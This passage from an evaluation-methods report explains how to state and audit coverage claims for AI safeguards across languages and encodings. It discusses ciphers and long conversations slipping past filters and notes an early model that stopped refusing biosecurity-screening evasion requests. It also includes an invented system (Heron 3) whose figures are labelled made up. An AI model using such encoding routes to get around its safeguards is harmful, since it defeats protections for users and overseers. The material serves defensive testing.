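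The researchers also prove that output filters can fail even when they have more computing time than the model. The proof concerns answers whose harm is hard to recognize, such as a business plan that quietly excludes certain customers. Where harm is easy to recognize, they note, an output filter is trivial to build. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) restates the proof and makes clear that it constructs a new measure of harm along with the new model. The proof therefore doesn't show that output filters must fail under a fixed definition of harm, such as working instructions for a weapon.

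The 2026 version concludes that filtering requires computing resources comparable to the model's own and access to its internals. The theorem doesn't establish this as a general requirement, because a weaker filter may be enough for a given model and a limited set of inputs. But the conclusion suggests a promising design. A filter that reads the model's activations can use the work the model has already done to interpret a message, so it can run with very little compute and doesn't have to decode anything itself. The final Anthropic system uses such a filter to screen all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a second filter that uses more compute.

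In *OMNIGUARD*, Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on encodings. They trained a small classifier on activations from the layer of Llama 3.3-70B where translations of the same sentence were most similar. It classified prompts correctly 86% of the time in 53 natural languages and 73% of the time in 20 ciphers. It was generally more accurate in the languages and ciphers that the model understood better, where protection matters most. However, as in the CREST tests, several of the test sets contain only harmful prompts, which inflates the accuracy of a classifier that flags too much. The 27% error rate in ciphers is also far too high to support a claim that the encoding doesn't matter.

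### Claims a defender can make

The safest claim names its encodings and excludes the rest. An illustrative version might read:

> With its filters on, the November release gives harmful answers to at most 2% of single-message English requests for help with fraud or weapons in each of the 12 encodings on the attached list. We make no claim about other encodings, or about two encodings used together.

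The list has to give exact settings, because a family name such as "letter substitution" covers far more than anyone tested. If a family has a clear set of possible settings, evaluators can test a random sample of them and make a statistical claim about the whole family. They should still test its best-known members separately. They should also report the share of requests that succeed in at least one of the 12 encodings, which can be much higher than 2%.

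A claim that extends beyond the listed encodings needs an argument based on the safeguard's design. A developer might state that a filter checks every request together with its answer, that it detects harmful weapons instructions in any form the model can write, and that skilled testers spent a stated number of hours looking for an exception without finding one. A single exception would refute the claim as worded, even if the failure rate on the listed encodings remained at zero.

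The developer can strengthen this argument by keeping some encodings out of development, as with held-out languages. Zhang and colleagues added four of their eleven forms six weeks after finalising their instructions to the model, so those four tested the defence on forms it wasn't built for. Passing tests on new families of encodings makes the design more credible, but it doesn't measure how well the defence would work on families nobody has tried.

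## Reporting a coverage claim and checking someone else's

Most published claims give one number for many languages. Someone who wants to rely on such a claim for Hausa needs to know how many Hausa requests the testers sent, who wrote them and how the system answered. In August 2026, Onuoha and colleagues looked for details like these in the public datasets that developers cite, and their method works for almost any multilingual safety test.

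### An audit of Hausa, Swahili and French

A language slice is the part of a multilingual dataset in one language. Onuoha and colleagues audited 7 slices in Hausa, 10 in Swahili and 8 in French, which they chose to represent low-, medium- and high-resource languages. The 25 slices come from 20 datasets and a retest of MultiJail that they didn't count as a dataset because it released no new data. One of the 20 datasets, NaijaOffens, is not available to anyone. Its repository is advertised as having 17,150 labelled tweets but contains no data.

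The auditors filled in the same 31 fields for every slice, including its size, script, licence and reviewers. They checked the paper's methods and per-language tables first, then the repository page, then the released files. Where these disagreed, they trusted the paper on how people made the data and the files on what was available. Checking the files is easy to skip, but they can differ from the paper. The paper on TukaBench, a jailbreak benchmark for African languages, describes 986 Hausa prompts, but the release contains 300.

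They then rated each slice, from "none" to "severe", on six kinds of gap. The first is the origin of the items. TukaBench's prompts were written in English, machine-translated, and then edited by native speakers, although some descriptions imply that native speakers wrote them.

The second is agreement between annotators. A common measure is kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

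If two people give the same label 60% of the time and chance alone would produce 50%, kappa is 0.2. Only 6 of the 25 slices had a published agreement figure of this kind for their own language. In AfriHate, a hate-speech dataset, kappa was 0.75 for Hausa and 0.55 for Swahili. The lowest value, 0.13, was for the Kenyan part of XTREMESPEECH, whose creators had recruited local fact-checkers and documented their work unusually well. The auditors think its categories (derogatory, exclusionary and dangerous speech) don't match distinctions that Kenyan annotators make. Some creators have a good reason to leave agreement out, because measuring it exposes more people to abusive text, but they should state that reason.

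Access was worst for Hausa. Besides NaijaOffens and TukaBench, a third Hausa set is available only on request, with no stated licence or size. All 25 slices are in Latin letters, so none supports a claim about Hausa written in Ajami, its Arabic-derived script.

The fourth kind of gap is missing harms. No Hausa slice covers self-harm, and in Swahili only translated and culturally adapted prompts do. But the amount of data in a language doesn't reliably predict which harms are missing. For example, Swahili has native material on misinformation because of research on an election, while French has only translations.

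The fifth is reused text. One Swahili resource has 101,014 labelled items, but it merges three earlier collections. The same pool of tweets appears in four of the audited datasets, so a filter that does well on two of them has not passed two independent tests.

The sixth kind of gap is a measured difference in quality, which the auditors could record only where one study had scored two of their languages in the same way. UbuntuGuard, a 2026 benchmark of safety policies and conversations in African languages, used the same process for Hausa and Swahili. It started from English questions written by experts, used models to generate the policies and dialogues, and machine-translated the results. One native speaker per language checked 20 sampled pairs. The benchmark set 70 as the minimum score for an acceptable translation.

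| Material | Hausa | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | 66.37 | 93.30 |
| Conversations | 93.31 | 96.99 |

The Hausa policies failed, but the creators released them anyway. Some of the gap could come from the automatic scoring, which isn't calibrated across languages, but that can't easily explain why Hausa conversations scored 27 points higher than Hausa policies. The policies' formal language seems to have been the problem. The human check was too small to settle the matter, because even 20 perfect pairs would be consistent with faults in up to 14% of the translations.

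Only one person rated each slice, and Onuoha and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure agreement among themselves, so their severity ratings are less reliable than their facts about individual datasets. They also found the datasets by following citations, so they probably missed some.

Their explanation for why long conversations still get past safeguards is weaker. They point out that Hausa and Swahili have almost no native conversation data for safety work. But in Marx and Dunaiski's tests, the same conversations got past safeguards at least as often in English, which has far more data, so a shortage of African-language data can't be the main cause.

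### What developers publish

Developers give many different numbers of languages, and these numbers don't all count the same thing.

| Developer and system | Languages | What the number counts | Who wrote the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 | 7 | Languages of harmful test requests | Not given with the results |
| Cohere, Aya Red-teaming | 8 | Languages of harmful test requests | Paid native speakers |
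| OpenAI, gpt-oss-safeguard | 14 | Languages of a general-knowledge test | Professional translators |
| OpenAI, GPT-4o | 45 | Languages that outside testers spoke | The testers |
| Cohere, Aya 101 | 101 | Languages of safety training data | Translation software |

The larger language counts have less to do with testing a safeguard. *Translating Safety* (Peppin, Fadaee and colleagues, 2024) describes training Aya 101, an open model, on refusals that software had translated into 101 languages. Human experts then found 78% to 89% fewer harmful answers to adversarial prompts. The count of 101 languages describes the training data and not the expert review, so the reduction is not a result for 101 languages.

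The figure of 45 languages for GPT-4o comes from OpenAI's answers in OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, which describe more than 100 outside red-teamers from 29 countries. A tester who speaks Swahili may still have done all the testing in English. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, is an open-weight filter that classifies text according to a policy the user supplies. *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* gives scores on a knowledge test in 14 languages, but OpenAI cautions that these don't directly assess how well the filter classifies content.

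Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, reports tests using single harmful requests in 16 policy areas in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. The model gave harmless answers 94.67% of the time on its own and 99.53% of the time with the instructions it receives on Claude.ai. It refused 0% of harmless requests on its own and 0.34% with those instructions. Anthropic names the version it tested, explains that the extra filters used in production were off, and labels the rates as covering "all tested languages", so it makes no claim about other languages.

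Anthropic doesn't report the number of requests or the unsafe-response rate for each of the seven languages. If each language had the same number of requests and a single language produced every failure, that language's unsafe-response rate would be 7 × 5.33% = 37% for the model on its own and 7 × 0.47% = 3.3% on Claude.ai. There is no sign that this happened, but a reader can't rule out a smaller disparity. The margins of error, ±0.73 and ±0.08 percentage points, apply only to the pooled rates. A table of results by language would show whether any language did much worse than the others.

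### A template, filled in for an invented system

The template below lists everything a reader needs to check a coverage claim. The right-hand column describes Heron 3, an invented chatbot, and all the figures in it are made up.

| Field | What to report | Heron 3 |
|---|---|---|
| System | Version, settings and filters | Version of 1 October 2026, with all filters on |
| Inputs | Languages, scripts and message format | 240 listed languages in their usual scripts, single messages |
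| Harms | Topics of the requests | Fraud, weapons and self-harm |
| Threshold | What counts as harmful, and the highest acceptable rate | Usable help with the harmful purpose, 3% |
| Choice of languages | How the testers chose them | 60 drawn at random from the 240 |
| Requests | Number, origin and checks | 300 per language, drawn separately from a bank of 5,000 English requests, translated by software and corrected by two native speakers |
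| Judge | Who labels answers, and how accurately | A language model that caught at least 87 of 100 planted harmful answers in every language tested |
| Results | Passes, failures and missing results | 55 passed, 2 failed, 3 had no qualified reviewer |
| Expiry | What ends the claim | Any change to the model or filters, or 1 April 2027 at the latest |

The "system" row matters most when comparing products. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), a safety index, tested closed models through the developers' own services but ran open models locally, without safety classifiers. That is realistic, since anyone can run an open model that way, but it means some scores include a provider's filters and others don't.

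A full report would also include a table with a row for each of the 60 languages. Four of Heron's rows might look like this:

| Slice | Unsafe answers flagged, out of 300 | 95% upper bound on unsafe rate | Answers showing incomprehension | Harmless requests refused | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil, Tamil script | 0 | 1.2% | 1% | 2% | Pass |
| Hausa, Latin script | 1 | 2.0% | 6% | 5% | Pass |
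| Tajik, Cyrillic script | 11 | 7.5% | 4% | 3% | Fail |
| Aymara, Latin script | – | – | – | – | No reviewer |

The upper bounds assume that the judge catches only 80% of harmful answers. Catching at least 87 of 100 planted answers supports this assumption, because a judge with a true catch rate of 80% would catch that many less than 5% of the time.

A language passes if the judge flags at most two of its 300 answers. This rule allows an occasional failure but rarely passes a language in which the safeguard is weak. If the true unsafe-response rate were 3%, the judge would flag about seven answers on average, and two or fewer only about 2% of the time.

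To be cautious, the developer counts the three languages without a reviewer as failures, which makes five out of 60. If 41 or more of the 240 languages were weak, a random draw of 60 would produce five or fewer failures only about 3% of the time. The developer can therefore write:

> With its filters on, the 1 October version of Heron 3 gives harmful answers to at most 3% of single-message requests for help with fraud, weapons or self-harm in at least 200 of the 240 languages on the attached list, each written in its usual script. We claim this with 95% confidence. Two tested languages, Tajik and Wolof, exceeded our limit. We make no claim about other scripts, mixed languages, encodings, long conversations, languages not on the list, or attackers who search for a weak language.

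The claim may look disappointing after 17,100 judged answers, since it allows for 40 weak languages. Only testing more languages would tighten it much.

### A weak version of the same claim

The developer's marketing department could describe the same tests like this:

> Heron 3 is safe in 240 languages. Our testers, who speak 64 languages, sent it more than 17,000 prompts, and 99.8% of its answers were harmless. It also performs strongly on three other multilingual safety benchmarks.

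All the figures after the first sentence could be accurate. Suppose the judge flagged 34 answers in total, 11 of them in Tajik, 9 in Wolof and 14 in the other 55 languages. Then 99.8% of the 17,100 answers were harmless according to the judge. The problems become clear phrase by phrase:

- "Heron 3" could be any version, with or without filters. Someone who builds a product on the model alone might assume that the result applies to it.
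- "is safe" has no threshold and names no harms. It also suggests that long conversations are safe, although nobody tested any.
- "in 240 languages" is the length of the list. The testers finished 57 languages, and two of those failed.
- "who speak 64 languages" describes the staff. It doesn't show which languages they tested, or whether anyone checked the translations.
- "more than 17,000 prompts" sounds like a large sample, but it comes to 300 per language. For a claim about languages, the sample size is closer to 57 than to 17,000.
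- "99.8% of its answers were harmless" is an average that hides Tajik, where the judge flagged 3.7% of answers. It also includes answers from a model that had misunderstood the request, and takes no account of harmful answers that the judge missed.
- "three other multilingual safety benchmarks" may not be independent evidence. If all three are translations of the same English prompts, they come close to being one test. If the prompts are public, the developer may have trained on them.

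The passage also gives no date and lists no exclusions. A reader who has only this version should ask for the table of language slices first, because it would settle most of these points. If the developer has no such table, the evidence supports at most a statement about the average answer in the languages tested.

### When a claim lapses

A claim about Heron's October version doesn't apply to its successor, and successors arrive quickly. Anthropic introduced Fable 5.2 on 9 November, ten weeks after the card for Fable 5.1 (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came about eleven weeks after its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Hiring and supervising native reviewers for 60 languages could easily take longer than that, so a claim might be out of date before its developer publishes it.

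A newer model can be less safe than its predecessor. In the seven-language test, the unsafe-response rate for Anthropic's model on its own rose from 3.1% for Fable 5 to 5.3% for Fable 5.1, while the rate on Claude.ai stayed at about 0.5%. A claim that the rate was at most 4% would have become false for the model on its own but remained true for Claude.ai.

Refusals can also change between versions of an unreleased model. In its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity group SecureBio describes testing an early version of the model with its biology filters switched off. That version rarely refused requests about evading screening, although earlier models tested in the same way had refused them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout. Testing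 only the complete product would therefore have missed the change, and anyone relying on the model's own refusals would have needed to retest within two weeks.

A model may change even if its name stays the same. OpenAI says in its GPT-5.6 system card that it keeps revising its models, so new scores for older ones may differ slightly from those it published before. Anthropic gives a similar warning because it routinely updates its tests. Comparing figures from two system cards can therefore mix a change in the model with a change in the test. To find out whether a safeguard has got worse, evaluators should run the old and new versions on the same requests with the same judge.

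Three other events end a claim even if the model's refusals stay the same. The first is that the model gets better at a language, so answers that were useless become usable. The second is a change to a filter, even one meant as an improvement, as HaloGuard's early trouble with non-Latin scripts showed. The third is a leak of the test items, after which a good score may show only that the model was trained on them. A fixed end date covers changes that nobody outside the company notices.

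### Which tests to rerun first

A full retest after every release would be too expensive, so evaluators need an order of priority. For a new version of Heron, a sensible order would be:

1. Ask harmless questions in all 240 languages, to find those in which the model has become more capable.
2. Send harmful requests in English, in the two languages that failed, in those that passed with one or two flagged answers, and in any that the first step picked out.
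3. Retest a random 15 of the 55 languages that passed.
4. Draw a new random sample for a new claim.

The third step works as an alarm. If the update had weakened 11 of the 55 languages, a random 15 would include at least one of them about 98% of the time. If all 15 still pass, the developer has some reason to keep the product available while the larger test runs. But 15 passes aren't enough to renew the original claim, which requires a fresh draw, mainly from the 180 languages whose results the developer has not seen.

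If only a filter has changed, evaluators can skip the harmless questions that test ability. They should start with paired harmful and harmless requests in several scripts, to catch both missed harm and new overblocking.

If test requests may have leaked, the first step is to write new ones of similar difficulty and send the model both sets in a few languages. Suppose Heron gives unsafe answers to 2 of 300 old requests in Hausa but to 15 of 300 new ones. Chance would rarely produce such a gap, so the developer should withdraw the claim and replace all the old requests before testing any other language.
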